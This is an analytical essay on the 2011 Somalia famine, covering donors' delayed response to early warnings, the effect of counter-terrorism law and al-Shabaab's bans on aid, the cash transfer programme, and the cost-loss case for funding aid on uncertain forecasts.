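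The events of 2011 can't show whether media coverage or the famine declaration moved donors to act, because heavy coverage began in June and July, around the time of the declaration. Oxfam America's *Food Crisis in the Horn of Africa Progress Report* credits the two together.

### An old pattern

In *Famine Early Warning and Response: The Missing Link* (1995), Buchanan-Smith and Davies had already documented the same gap between warning and response in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Kenya. In Sudan in 1991, donors were reluctant to help a government that had criticised the first Gulf War.

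In Niger in 2005, the World Food Programme began delivering food in February, but donors gave little until the crisis was obvious in August. By then, helping each person cost more than three times as much. Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, was also at fault because he refused to acknowledge the emergency and suppressed press reports about it.

Donors have also moved quickly when they had a political reason to. They responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000, when the country was at war with Eritrea, but gave much more aid and gave it much faster in 2003. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Ethiopia an important ally, and Bailey argues that Western governments feared a famine might bring down its government, as earlier famines had helped to do.

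### How donors explained themselves

The Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry, was the third-largest donor to the Horn of Africa in 2011. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, reviewed DFID's record in *DFID's Humanitarian Emergency Response in the Horn of Africa* (2012). DFID knew about the crisis as it developed and began to increase its spending in Somalia in November 2010. By March 2011 it had spent an extra £21.8 million there, which ICAI judged insufficient.

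DFID held back larger sums because it wanted governments in the region to take responsibility for their own people and other donors to pay their share. In Kenya, where the government did not declare an emergency until 30 May, DFID chose to press for national leadership before paying for a major response. It also lobbied other donor governments to do more.

Some charities and some of DFID's own staff thought DFID should "stick its neck out" and that a large early payment would have persuaded other donors better than lobbying did. ICAI partly agreed. It thought DFID was right to wait for national governments, because stepping in early could have encouraged dependence on donors, but should then have led instead of waiting for other donors. This argument for waiting for governments hardly applies to southern Somalia, where no effective national government existed to take the lead.

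DFID was also short of people and flexible money. It had only two humanitarian advisers for Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia when the crisis began. The development secretary had to approve all humanitarian spending. He did so quickly, but preparing the requests took much of the advisers' time at the height of the crisis. ICAI recommended that DFID agree triggers for early action with other organisations in advance. DFID accepted this and set a deadline of March 2013, but when the deadline arrived it recorded the work as "off track" (DFID 2013).

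Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) describes its doubts more frankly in its *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011*. Its staff in Nairobi and Canberra saw early in 2011 that conditions in Somalia were deteriorating and recognised the warnings, but the country had been in trouble before without falling into famine. They expected the good harvest of mid-2010 and money from Somalis abroad to limit the harm. Without a famine declaration, they also found it hard to justify putting Somalia ahead of other crises.

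Australia was new to the region. It had recruited only about a quarter of the 20 or so staff it planned for its East Africa office, and it looked to more experienced donors for guidance. DFAT says Australia was less likely to act early because Britain and the United States had partly failed to do so. Britain, meanwhile, was trying to get other donors to share the cost. Each donor's position was defensible on its own, but together these positions gave every donor a reason to wait for another.

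Before the famine declaration, Australia made two grants for Somalia totalling A$4.2 million, and part of the second was for work in Kenya. It gave about A$61 million for Somalia that year, at least 93 per cent of it after the declaration. Within five days of the declaration, it announced A$33 million for the World Food Programme's work in Somalia.

### Did donors wait for proof of mass death?

Critics have often said that donors and aid agencies waited for disaster before responding. In *Lessons learned can help prevent future disasters and save lives*, the press release for *A Dangerous Delay*, Oxfam said that many donors "wanted proof of a humanitarian catastrophe" before acting to prevent one. Green, then Oxfam's head of research, went further in *East Africa food crisis*, writing that the system was largely unable to respond "until people actually started dying".

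Donors roughly doubled their funding for Somalia in the month after the UN announced that death rates had passed the famine threshold. They had not done so in response to high malnutrition in January or the failure of the rains in May. This timing is consistent with the accounts of interviewees who said that donors wanted mortality figures, and of Australian officials who wanted a declaration.

Donors did give some aid before the famine was declared. By March 2011 Britain had spent £21.8 million, about a fifth of the £108 million it budgeted for Somalia from October 2010 to March 2012. The United States increased its aid to Ethiopia that month, but its main increase in Somalia came only in August. Britain's largest increase for the region began in early July, before the declaration.

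Donors had a forecast and malnutrition data, and not acting on them was a serious failure. The phrase can also suggest that donors knew how many people were dying and decided to wait for more deaths, but nobody had death figures for May or June until the July surveys.

Reasonable doubt about the rains also explains some of the delay up to April, but the incentives of officials and agencies better explain the delay in the weeks after the 6 May alert.

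Donors soon showed they could fund aid on the basis of a forecast when a food crisis threatened the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Niger's president appealed for help in October 2011, and one charity worker described the early support from donors as "almost a blank cheque". FEWS NET expected nothing worse than Phase 3 there, two phases below Famine. Bailey thinks donors and agencies were keen to show they had learned from Somalia, which for once made early action the politically safer choice. However, a large funding gap opened as the crisis grew.

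The 2011 drought also hit Ethiopia and Kenya, which relied on many of the same donors as Somalia. The IASC, a committee through which the main international aid agencies coordinate, found that aid reached most people in time in those two countries but failed to prevent famine in Somalia. Hillier and Dempsey consider the response late in all three. Officials were cautious and agencies slow in all three countries, so this can't fully explain why only Somalia had a famine. Bailey puts more weight on politics, and argues that Western donors cared more about keeping aid from al-Shabaab than about preventing a famine in the areas it controlled.

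## How war and counter-terrorism law blocked aid

Few agencies could still work in southern Somalia in 2011, so even a government that believed every warning would have struggled to get food to the people who needed it. This gave donors who waited a defence that did not depend on doubting the forecasts.

Seal and Bailey list five conditions agencies need before they can act on a warning, and argue that none was properly met in southern Somalia.

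| Condition | What it requires | Southern Somalia before the famine |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | An agency or its partner already works in the area | The World Food Programme (WFP) had left |
| Access | Armed groups let it reach people | Al-Shabaab had banned WFP and restricted others |
| Operational capacity | It has the staff and supplies to meet the need | Most agencies managed their projects from Nairobi |
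| Funding | Enough money arrives in time | Funding for the south halved between 2008 and 2011 |
| Legal protection | Staff don't fear prosecution for doing their jobs | Paying al-Shabaab could be a crime in the United States |

### The World Food Programme leaves

WFP was by far the largest agency in Somalia. In 2009 it fed 3.2 million people, nearly half the population, according to WFP's *Summary Evaluation Report* (2012). That year it also took over the areas where the charity CARE had worked until al-Shabaab forced it out. This made WFP the only major supplier of food aid in al-Shabaab's territory, and it had no plan in case it too had to leave.

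Aid work in Somalia was dangerous. The UN Monitoring Group on Somalia (2010), a panel that investigates breaches of UN sanctions, reported that ten aid workers died in attacks in 2009 and that kidnappers were still holding ten others. Al-Shabaab fighters looted aid offices and used UN vehicles in suicide bombings. The World Food Programme lost 14 staff and contractors from 2006 onwards.

Evidence then emerged that much of the food was being diverted. In June 2009 Britain's Channel 4 News reported that traders were selling WFP food in Somali markets. The Monitoring Group later interviewed transporters and others in the supply chain, who said that local partner organisations and WFP's local staff typically took about 30 per cent of a shipment, the transporter 10 per cent, and the armed group in control of the area 5 to 10 per cent. The intended recipients got the remaining 50 to 55 per cent.

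These figures rest on interviews, and the UN's top aid official in Somalia called the report "completely misleading", according to KFF's *U.N. Official Calls Report On WFP In Somalia 'Misleading'*. WFP's own inspectors had concluded that about 10 per cent of the food in Mogadishu and nearby Afgoye reached the markets, because recipients sold some of their rations. But an external audit published by WFP (2011) found that this estimate rested on too small a sample and that later data did not support the claim that recipients were the only sellers, so nobody had a reliable figure.

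Even by the Monitoring Group's estimate, between 5 and 11 tonnes of food reached the recipients for every tonne that armed groups took (50 / 10 and 55 / 5). The true ratio was probably lower, because fighters' families also registered for rations. Still, stopping the shipments to deprive al-Shabaab of food would have deprived civilians of several times as much.

WFP suspended its work in al-Shabaab's areas in January 2010 without warning the other UN agencies. WFP (2010) blamed al-Shabaab's threats, attacks and "unacceptable conditions". Seal and Bailey think donors' worries about diverted food almost certainly contributed too. The US government supplied about 60 per cent of WFP's funding for Somalia, and the Monitoring Group's preliminary findings had attracted attention in Washington before its full report came out in March.

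Al-Shabaab then banned WFP, saying its food undercut local farmers (HeraldNet's *U.N. report*). WFP could not easily refute this because, according to its evaluators, it had done too little analysis of how food aid affected Somali farming. By mid-2011, however, there was almost no local harvest for food aid to compete with.

WFP expected al-Shabaab to lift the ban, so it did little to find another way of working or to persuade other agencies to take its place. Donations for its Somali operations collapsed in 2010 and recovered only after the famine declaration. When the UN declared famine, the agencies in the food cluster were together reaching about 770,000 people a month, according to OCHA's *Somalia Situation Report No. 14* (2011).

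### What an aid worker risked

In 2008 the US State Department put al-Shabaab on its main list of terrorist organisations, which made it a federal crime to give the group "material support". The government also barred all financial transactions with it, as Verdict's *Starvation in Somalia* (2011) explains.

Al-Shabaab charged agencies for access. An agency that refused to pay at a roadblock might not get its food through, but paying could expose it to prosecution in the United States, and perhaps elsewhere. *Countering Terror in Humanitarian Crises* (2012), from the Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research, lists Britain, Canada and Australia among the countries that had also acted to criminalise dealings with the group. Even agencies that paid nothing feared prosecution if fighters took some of their food.

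American officials insisted that the law had never prohibited humanitarian aid to Somalia. But Jeremy Konyndyk, then at the charity Mercy Corps, told a Senate hearing that the law automatically exempted only medical supplies and religious materials. Agencies typically needed a licence for anything else, and getting one was "massively time-consuming". He also said that USAID had stopped processing new grants after it raised concerns about diverted aid in April 2009, so existing programmes closed as their agreements expired (Charity & Security Network (2011)).

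American contributions to WFP in Somalia dropped from $150 million to $13 million in 2010, according to The World's *US eases aid restrictions on Somalia* (2011). Verdict puts total American aid to the country at about $237 million in 2008 and $20 million in 2011, though officials said in August 2011 that they had already delivered about $80 million. The European Union also cut its funding for the south.

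The US government eased the rules on 2 August 2011, 13 days after the famine declaration. In the State Department's *Briefing on Somalia and Delivery of Humanitarian Assistance*, officials promised that agencies working with the US government would not face prosecution for "good-faith efforts" to deliver food. When a reporter asked whether this was a real change or just reassurance, an official confirmed that the government could now give its partners grants under a wider licence, which allowed activities the old rules had not.

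OFAC's *Somalia Sanctions* (2011), guidance from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, gave the wider permission only to the State Department, USAID, and their contractors and grantees. Charities without American government money were assured only that food or medicine that ended up with al-Shabaab members would not be "a focus" for enforcement, and nor would unintentional payments if the charity had no reason to know it was dealing with al-Shabaab. A charity facing large or repeated demands was supposed to consult the Treasury first. The Justice Department, which would have brought any criminal case, said nothing publicly. In November the Treasury refused to issue a general licence for aid groups and offered to consider applications one at a time (Charity & Security Network).

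Fear of prosecution is hard to separate from fear of al-Shabaab. In the August briefing, an official called safety and access "the number one issue". Daniel Maxwell, who led research on the famine at Tufts University, found that agencies were so worried about their legal position and reputation that they pulled out even from places where they still had some access (Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*). Both accounts can be true, since a manager deciding whether to send staff into al-Shabaab's territory had to consider both risks.

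The speed of the change makes the law a weaker excuse for donors. Aid agencies had to follow the existing rules, but the American government could change them. It did so within two weeks once it saw a reason to, and it could have issued the same licence in March.

### Al-Shabaab's part

Al-Shabaab made the famine worse in several ways besides banning WFP. Taxation was one of the main complaints among the households Maxwell and Majid interviewed. Al-Shabaab collected regular taxes and made extra demands. It also took over zakat, the alms Muslims give to the poor, and kept much of the benefit for itself. Many wealthier families moved away to escape the taxes, so poor households lost both the alms and the neighbours who might have lent to them.

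As the crisis deepened, al-Shabaab restricted people's movements and limited how much news left its territory. Its military blockades pushed food prices up further. Freedom to move was particularly important because people whom aid could not reach might still get it by travelling to Mogadishu, Kenya or Ethiopia.

In July 2011 an al-Shabaab spokesman announced that the group would welcome back agencies without a hidden agenda. About a week later the UN declared famine. Al-Shabaab called the declaration propaganda and said the ban remained in force. In November, while the famine continued, it banned another 16 UN agencies and charities.

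Seal and Bailey think al-Shabaab's accusation of "illicit activities" was probably nonsense, but that it reasonably suspected the agencies of having links to its enemies. The UN ran the main aid effort while also backing the Transitional Federal Government and the African Union force fighting al-Shabaab. This helps explain the bans, but it doesn't excuse al-Shabaab for keeping food from people it governed and taxed.

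Al-Shabaab's local commanders varied in how they treated aid. American officials said some had let food through, and Maxwell and Majid note that al-Shabaab sometimes protected aid distributions better than government forces did.

### Did donors withhold aid to weaken al-Shabaab?

Seal and Bailey argue that Western donors' main aim in Somalia was to undermine al-Shabaab. They say the famine appears to have resulted from "politically motivated" acts by several parties, including donors who withheld money and neighbouring countries whose military operations made famine more likely. The strongest version of this argument is that governments deliberately let people in al-Shabaab's areas go hungry to weaken the group.

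The charge that a donor intended to starve the area is unproven. Seal and Bailey admit that the full facts "may never come to light", and they cite no document or official showing such intent. A government determined to keep its money from al-Shabaab, and willing to accept the consequences for civilians, would also have cut funding and tightened the rules. This motive fits US actions better, because the United States cut its aid well before the drought, after reports of diverted food, and relaxed its rules soon after famine was declared.

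There is good evidence for the weaker charge. Maxwell says that until the declaration, governments clearly put counter-terrorism ahead of humanitarian aid. One American official more or less conceded that these priorities had changed, telling reporters that there was some risk of aid reaching terrorists, but that the scale of the crisis meant "we have to put assistance first" (The Christian Science Monitor).

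### The agencies that stayed

Money could have made a difference in the south, because Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several Islamic charities kept working in al-Shabaab's areas before and during the famine, with some restrictions. Seal and Bailey point out that these organisations operated mostly outside the UN's cluster system, so al-Shabaab had less reason to see them as agents of its enemies.

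Their example has limits, because none of them had fed people on WFP's scale. Many Islamic charities eventually had the same access problems as Western ones, and much of the aid from Turkey and the Gulf stayed in and around Mogadishu. Al-Shabaab could also withdraw its permission. IASC lists the International Committee of the Red Cross among the organisations the group banned.

### Cash instead of food

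The cash programme that began after the declaration is the best evidence of what was possible. Somalis abroad already sent money home through *hawala* companies, private transfer firms with agents across the country. Aid agencies could use the same firms to pay families, who then bought food from traders. This avoided the convoys, and Maxwell found that traders were much better than aid agencies at negotiating passage across front lines.

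In *Final monitoring report of the Somalia cash and voucher transfer programme*, Longley, Dunn and Brewin (2012) followed 14 charities that distributed $50.6 million to 136,673 households between September 2011 and March 2012. Most households received $75 to $125 a month in cash, and the rest got vouchers worth $51 to $65 for flour, rice, sugar and oil. Dunn, Brewin and Scek (2013) report in *Cash and Voucher Monitoring Group* that the programme was reaching more than a fifth of the households in crisis by December 2011.

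| | Al-Shabaab areas | Government areas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households in the programme | 47% | 53% |
| Planned payments delivered | 42% | 85% |
| Delivered by international charities | 38% | 94% |
| Delivered by local partners | 52% | 75% |

Fewer than half the planned payments got through in al-Shabaab's areas, though local organisations did noticeably better there than international ones. Al-Shabaab shut down two projects run by international charities and suspended a local organisation that reportedly refused to pay a 30 per cent tax. The monitors could not collect data in Bay and Bakool, where the two projects had been. Kenyan and Ethiopian troops also entered the south during the programme, which made deliveries harder.

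The monitors put the money lost to diversion at $18,940, or 0.04 per cent of the cash, and found no confirmed case of money reaching an armed group. *Monitoring results of the Somalia cash and voucher transfer programme*, a shorter article by the same three researchers for Humanitarian Practice Network, gives a higher figure of up to $66,000, or 0.2 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because they come from asking recipients whether they had paid anyone to get their money, and a displaced family might not dare to report the person who controlled its camp. They also aren't directly comparable with the Monitoring Group's estimate of 45 to 50 per cent for food, which came from people in the transport business describing a different part of the chain. Even so, cash diversion would have to be hundreds of times higher than the monitors found to match the estimate for food.

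Recipients of the cash were soon eating more. At the start, households ate little more than one meal a day, and over three-quarters reported going to bed hungry, going a whole day without eating or having no food in the house. After three months, adults were eating two meals a day and children three. After six months, none of the rural households surveyed reported those signs of severe hunger. The monitors had no comparison group, and there was a good harvest during the same months, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the cash.

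Monitors found that food prices fell during the harvest months, although critics of cash aid had feared that it would raise them. This is weaker evidence of how cash would have affected prices in early 2011, when local grain was running out.

The agencies' long argument over whether to give food or cash delayed the programme, as CALP Network's *Risk-verse to Risk-willing* notes, even though charities had run small cash projects in Somalia since 2003. According to ODI, the London think tank that managed the monitoring, an external evaluation later found that cash was the right response and that critics had held it to different standards from food aid.

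### The same drought in Ethiopia and Kenya

The IASC commissioned four rapid evaluations of the drought response, one for each of three countries and one for the region. They drew on documents, interviews, field visits and workshops, so their findings are more informed judgements than measurements. They are fairly credible on the failures in Somalia because the IASC represents the aid agencies, and its synthesis blames the agencies' own leaders there as well as al-Shabaab and Western counter-terrorism policy.

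Ethiopia responded best. Its government had a well-developed system for managing food crises and worked closely with donors and agencies. Warnings led to some early action, although negotiations over how many people needed help caused delays. In Kenya, the government and aid agencies largely failed to act on the warnings and responded slowly, but most people who needed aid received it in time.

Kenya is the more useful comparison, because the response there was also late but no famine followed. But Somalis were in a more desperate position to begin with, so the comparison can't show how much Somalia's war, the lack of a government in the south and the ban on WFP each mattered.

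Agencies had access to the refugee camps in Ethiopia, and the government there was competent, but IASC excludes the emergency response for refugees from its praise and reports that Somalis moving to Ethiopia suffered some of the worst mortality. Maxwell and Majid found that Ethiopia's refugee authorities knew too little about conditions across the border, and that the number of arrivals and their terrible condition kept surprising them. Earlier preparation could have helped these people without anyone negotiating with al-Shabaab.

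### What earlier money could have achieved

In January 2011, FSNAU counted 855,000 rural and urban people in crisis in the south, or about 142,500 households of six, close to the number the charities enrolled later in the year. Giving each household $100 a month in cash from April to July would have cost roughly $57 million, less than a fifth of what donors had given to the whole Somalia appeal by 20 July.

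If 42 per cent of the payments had got through, as later happened in al-Shabaab's areas, they would have been enough to fully support about 60,000 households, or 360,000 people. The number could have been lower, because grain was scarcer in the spring and $100 might have bought less. It could also have been higher, because the Kenyan army had not yet invaded and al-Shabaab had not yet banned the other 16 organisations. Either way, most people in crisis would have gone without full support, but several hundred thousand would have had money for food before the deaths peaked.

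Agencies could have done more in Mogadishu, where WFP had served cooked meals since 2007 and kept working after it left the rest of the south. Fighting continued in the city until al-Shabaab withdrew in August 2011, and camp owners took some of the aid. But the ban on WFP in the countryside can't explain why displaced people found so little help in Mogadishu, where they were dying at more than twice the famine threshold in July.

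## When acting on an uncertain forecast pays

Even if FEWS NET's March 2011 alert had given a probability of famine, an official would still have needed to know how likely a crisis must be before early aid is worth paying for. That threshold depends on what the aid costs and how much harm it prevents, and it is often well below 50 per cent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose early action costs C whether or not the crisis comes, and a crisis that nobody has prepared for causes a loss of L. Assume for now that early action prevents the whole loss. A donor that acts always pays C. A donor that waits loses L if the crisis comes and nothing if it doesn't, so with a crisis probability of p, waiting costs p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when:

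p × L > C, or p > C / L

If early action costs $10 million and the crisis would cost $30 million, the donor should act once the probability of a crisis passes one in three. Up to two-thirds of these early payments may prove unnecessary, and the donor will still spend less over many seasons than it would by waiting.

Bailey made this argument with figures for two drought-prone areas. In Wajir, in northern Kenya, he put early action at $85 million and a single emergency response at $257 million, a threshold of 33 per cent. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million, a threshold of 13 per cent. He concluded that donors could mistakenly fund early action three times in Wajir, and eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency response would cost. This slightly overstates the number of false alarms donors could fund, because they also pay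 for early action in the year when drought comes. The break-even point is about two false alarms for each real drought in Wajir and between six and seven in southern Ethiopia.

Early action rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents half, the donor still pays C but avoids only half of L, so the thresholds double to 66 and 26 per cent. If it prevents a quarter, the threshold in Wajir passes 100 per cent, and acting early would cost more than it saved even if drought were certain.

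### What the cost figures contain

Bailey took his numbers from Cabot Venton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Early Response and Disaster Resilience*, and they don't quite measure what the rule requires. The study modelled a drought as severe as that of 2011 and added up the aid people would need over five years and the value of the animals that would die. For 367,000 people in Wajir, the total was $257 million with late aid and $85 million with early action. The $85 million is the aid and livestock losses that remain after early action. The programme of buying animals, providing feed and treating the herds cost a further $5.8 million.

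The correct threshold depends on how much the donor must commit before knowing whether the rains will fail.

| | Wajir | Southern Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Aid and livestock losses with late aid | $257m | $1,614m |
| Aid and livestock losses with early action | $85m | $209m |
| Cost of the early programme | $5.8m | $102m |
| Threshold on Bailey's figures | 33% | 13% |
| Threshold if only the programme is paid for in advance | 3% | 7% |
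| Threshold if the food and other aid are too | 30% | 12% |

For Wajir, the 3 per cent threshold is the programme's cost divided by what it saves (5.8 / (257 − 85)). If the donor also commits the $66 million of aid in advance, only the $19 million of livestock losses still depends on the drought, and the threshold rises to 30 per cent (72 / (257 − 19)). Bailey's figures are therefore about right for a donor that commits everything early, but too cautious for one that can hold the food back.

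The savings are less certain. Bailey used the study's best case, which includes feed and veterinary care. The model could not represent these directly, so Cabot Venton and colleagues simulated healthier animals by increasing rainfall by about 25 per cent. When early action consisted only of buying animals and delivering cheaper food, the estimated savings fell from $257 million to $150 million in Wajir and from $1,614 million to $950 million in southern Ethiopia. With these lower figures, Bailey's method would give thresholds of 58 and 59 per cent. Cabot Venton and colleagues also acknowledge that neither country had the capacity to buy animals on the scale they assumed.

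Much of the saving in Wajir comes from the price of food. The study priced food at $889 a tonne for a late response and $487 for an early one, the latter figure taken from a safety-net programme in Ethiopia. If food had cost as much in an early response as in a late one, the $85 million would have risen to about $140 million, and Bailey's threshold from 33 to 54 per cent. In southern Ethiopia the threshold would have risen only from 13 to 16 per cent, because livestock make up 71 per cent of the loss there.

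Cabot Venton and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative, and some are. They assumed a severe drought every five years, though it may be every three. They also put no value on human deaths in Wajir or southern Ethiopia, which understates the benefit of acting early. But they counted the cost of all the food households would need, and donors often deliver less, so their estimate for a late response is often higher than what donors actually pay. Their estimated savings over 20 years, $392 million in Wajir and about $3.1 billion in southern Ethiopia, also assume that agencies act early in every drought year and in no other, which would require a perfect forecast.

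### Later estimates

A 2013 follow-up for the British government, *The Economics of Early Response and Resilience*, added Bangladesh, Mozambique and Niger. It found that early response cost between 7 and 71 per cent as much as late response. Much of that range depends on what the analysts counted. In Mozambique early response cost 27 per cent as much when they counted only aid, and 7 per cent when they added households' losses. In Niger the figures were 52 and 29 per cent.

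The follow-up calls economic concerns about false alarms "unwarranted", arguing that donors can afford two to six of them for each correct early response. Its own figures don't support this for Bangladesh, where early response cost 71 per cent as much as late response. At that ratio, donors could afford fewer than one false alarm for every two correct responses.

The savings look smaller still in Somalia. Cabot Venton (2018), in *Economics of Resilience to Drought*, modelled 3.4 million people over 15 years and found that early response cut the cost of aid from $963 million to $743 million. Households also kept $240 million in income and livestock, which brought the net cost down to $503 million. Early food was only 4 per cent cheaper than late food, compared with 45 per cent in the Wajir estimate. If a donor had to commit all this aid on a forecast, these totals imply that acting early would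 pay only when the probability of a crisis was above about 77 per cent counting aid alone, or 62 per cent including what households kept (743 / (963 + 240)).

Those thresholds are too high if aid does some good even when the forecast is wrong, as it usually would in Somalia, where many families are short of food in ordinary years. The thresholds also depend on the model's early and late scenarios, which Cabot Venton says rest mainly on "logical deduction, not field data". The model's cost estimates assume that all aid is food, although about 65 per cent of the emergency response in Somalia was cash.

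A companion summary, *Economics of Resilience to Drought in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia* (Cabot Venton, 2018), estimated the saving in aid across the three countries at $1.6 billion over 15 years, or $2.5 billion including households' avoided losses. It found no definitive measure of when to trigger an early response, so the model estimates the value of good timing but doesn't show how to achieve it.

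De Brauw (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Anticipatory Action*, examined what a donor gains by giving people the same money before a drought instead of after it. He counted what people ate during the drought and the income they kept by not selling animals, then weighed these against the cost of helping people whom the drought missed. For 41,200 people in Lesotho during the 2023–24 drought, he estimated gains of $264,000 in consumption and $635,000 in income over five years, together about $22 a person.

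De Brauw judged the cost of helping the wrong people to be negligible, because the programme reached only 5.9 per cent of those in need. He expects this cost to grow faster as programmes cover more people. His estimate comes from a year when the drought arrived, so it can't show what the programme would lose if the forecast were wrong.

### Why "dollars saved per dollar" misleads

Agencies often reduce the case for early action to a single ratio. WFP's *Saving lives, time and money* claims up to $7 in avoided losses and added benefits for each dollar, from a study of ten countries. Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* claims up to $3. Both figures are for the best result. WFP's *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (2026) reports that the Food and Agriculture Organization found benefit-cost ratios from 0.46 to 7.1, so at least one project returned less than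 half of what it cost.

A benefit-cost ratio measured in a crisis year also leaves out false alarms. If early action returns $7 per dollar when the crisis comes and nothing when it doesn't, it breaks even when the probability of a crisis is one in seven. If half the payouts follow false alarms, the average return is $3.50 per dollar.

Very large benefit-cost ratios usually come from dividing a large saving by a small part of its cost. The 2012 study divided a saving of $107 million by the $275,000 cost of buying animals in Wajir, and reported $390 of benefits per dollar. About $73 million of that saving came from assuming that early food was cheaper, which is unrelated to buying animals.

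WFP's own average of $3.40 saved per dollar spent covers 19 kinds of preparation, including training, warehouses and registration software. The savings are in the cost of responding to emergencies, so the average is little help in deciding whether to pay families on the basis of a forecast.

Manis (2018), in *Cost-effectiveness in humanitarian aid and development*, reviewed the evidence for the British government and found nothing conclusive, because most of the papers only asserted that early help was important. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* still lists the financial return on acting early, compared with ordinary aid after a shock, as something researchers need to understand better. Popular figures can also change as people repeat them. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* traced one claim about a one-off investment of $800 million in early warning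 to a ten-year-old estimate of the annual cost.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To use the cost-loss rule in advance, a donor needs a trigger, a measurable condition that releases money. A hit is a crisis for which the trigger released money, a miss is a crisis for which it did not, and a false alarm is a payout with no crisis.

The table covers 20 invented seasons, five of which end in crisis. Forecasters gave a 67 per cent chance of crisis in three seasons, two of which ended in crisis. They gave 40 per cent in five seasons, with two crises, and 20 per cent in another five, with one. They saw almost no risk in the other seven, and no crises followed. Each payout costs $10 million and prevents the whole loss if a crisis occurs. The last two columns add the payouts to the losses from missed crises.

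| Trigger | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total if a crisis costs $30m | Total if a crisis costs $75m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 | 5 | 0 | $150m | $375m |
| Pay at 60% | 2 | 3 | 1 | $120m | $255m |
| Pay at 40% | 4 | 1 | 4 | $110m | $155m |
| Pay at 20% | 5 | 0 | 8 | $130m | $130m |
| Pay every season | 5 | 0 | 15 | $200m | $200m |

Lowering the trigger from 60 to 40 per cent prevents two more crises but adds three more false alarms. Lowering it again to 20 per cent prevents the last crisis but adds four more false alarms. For this second reduction, the donor spends another $50 million, which is worthwhile if a crisis costs $75 million but not if it costs $30 million. If early action prevents only half of a $30 million loss, the 60 per cent trigger breaks even with doing nothing, and the lower triggers lose money.

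When a crisis costs $75 million, paying every season is much cheaper than never paying. Crises occur in a quarter of seasons, well above the 13 per cent threshold, so the donor doesn't need a forecast to justify helping. This supports a permanent safety net where droughts are frequent and expensive, with forecasts used to decide when to add to it.

Forecasters summarise a trigger's record in several ways. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a simulation of flood warnings, uses the hit rate (the share of crises that the trigger caught), the false alarm ratio (the share of payouts with no crisis) and the threat score (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms). In the table, the 40 per cent trigger has a hit rate of 80 per cent, a false alarm ratio of 50 per cent and the highest threat score, 44 per cent. But the threat score gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so the 20 per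 cent trigger scores lower even though it is better when a miss costs $75 million and a false alarm $10 million. *Socio-meteorology* therefore also compares total losses with and without the warning system.

Both the rule and the table assume that forecasters' probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, a crisis follows 40 per cent of the forecasts that give it a 40 per cent chance. *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) warns that inaccurate probabilities will lead funds either to miss disasters or to waste money on false alarms until donors withdraw. Accuracy is hard to establish from so short a record. With five crises, a single extra miss lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points, and a trigger chosen because it would have worked best in the past will probably do worse in future.

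Lead time, the interval between the trigger and the crisis, matters as much as accuracy. A trigger that releases money two weeks before people run out of food counts as a correct forecast, but an agency that needs three to five months to start a programme can do little with the money in that time. Earlier triggers rely on weaker evidence. In 2011 the March alert came four months before the famine declaration, and the much firmer alert of 6 May came eleven weeks before it.

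### What a fund can afford

The trigger also determines how much money a fund needs. With the 40 per cent trigger, the fund makes a $10 million payout in eight of the 20 seasons, so it needs $4 million a season on average. It needs $1.5 million with the 60 per cent trigger and $6.5 million with the 20 per cent trigger. A donor willing to give only $2 million a season must either choose a higher trigger and accept more misses, or keep the 40 per cent trigger, cut each payout to $5 million and help fewer people.

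A fund that holds only enough money to meet its average needs will sometimes run out. Over five seasons, the 40 per cent trigger should lead to two payouts on average. If the seasons are independent, the chance of three or more is still 32 per cent, and a fund holding $20 million could not cover the third. But droughts can last from one season into the next, as in 2010 and 2011, which makes several payouts in a row more likely.

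### Small sums first

Bailey proposes that donors fund the response in stages. After the first warning, they would release a small sum for joint planning and for "no regret" options, which bring some benefit whether or not the crisis comes. They would release larger sums at agreed points, such as the failure of the rains.

Suppose the first warning puts the chance of a $30 million crisis at 20 per cent. Doing nothing would cost $6 million on average, so a $10 million programme isn't justified. But suppose spending $1 million now on staff and contracts lets the agency delay the other $9 million for two months and still deliver in time. By then, the forecast has a one-in-five chance of having risen to 60 per cent; otherwise it will have fallen to 10. If the agency spends the rest only when the forecast rises, the average cost is $5.2 million (1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 30). The preparation is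 therefore worth paying for, even though the full programme will follow only one time in five.

The plan fails if the second payment is late. The $35 million that the UN pooled fund released for Somalia in February 2011 could have served as the first payment, but donors had not agreed on a second.

*No regrets* is a matter of degree. If an action costs $1 million and brings $900,000 of benefits even in a good year, the donor risks only $100,000 on the forecast, so the probability threshold for acting falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Vaccinating livestock and repairing important water sources are useful in most years, and *Forecasting vegetation condition for drought early warning systems in pastoral communities* (2019), a study of drought forecasting in Kenya, suggests doing both on an early alert.

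But some investments that seem safe can fail in the conditions they are meant for. Cabot Venton and colleagues estimated that shallow wells return $26 for each dollar spent, compared with $6 for deep boreholes that each serve 5,000 people, but they also warned that shallow wells can run dry in a drought.

### Money taken from people already hungry

The most serious objection to paying on a forecast is that someone else may need the money now. *CERES* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting food crises, acknowledges that a false top-level alert could divert resources from genuine crises. Bailey found in 2013 that humanitarian needs were increasingly going unmet even though donors were spending more, and WFP reported in 2026 that funding was still not keeping pace with needs.

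For example, $10 million would give 25,000 households, or about 150,000 people, $100 a month for four months. An agency can give it to people who are certainly hungry. If it instead gives the money to people in an area with a 40 per cent chance of crisis, on average only 60,000 of them will need it. Early aid would be the better choice only if it did two and a half times as much good for each of those people. It may do that much good where it saves a family's breeding herd, but the cost studies don't show that it generally does.

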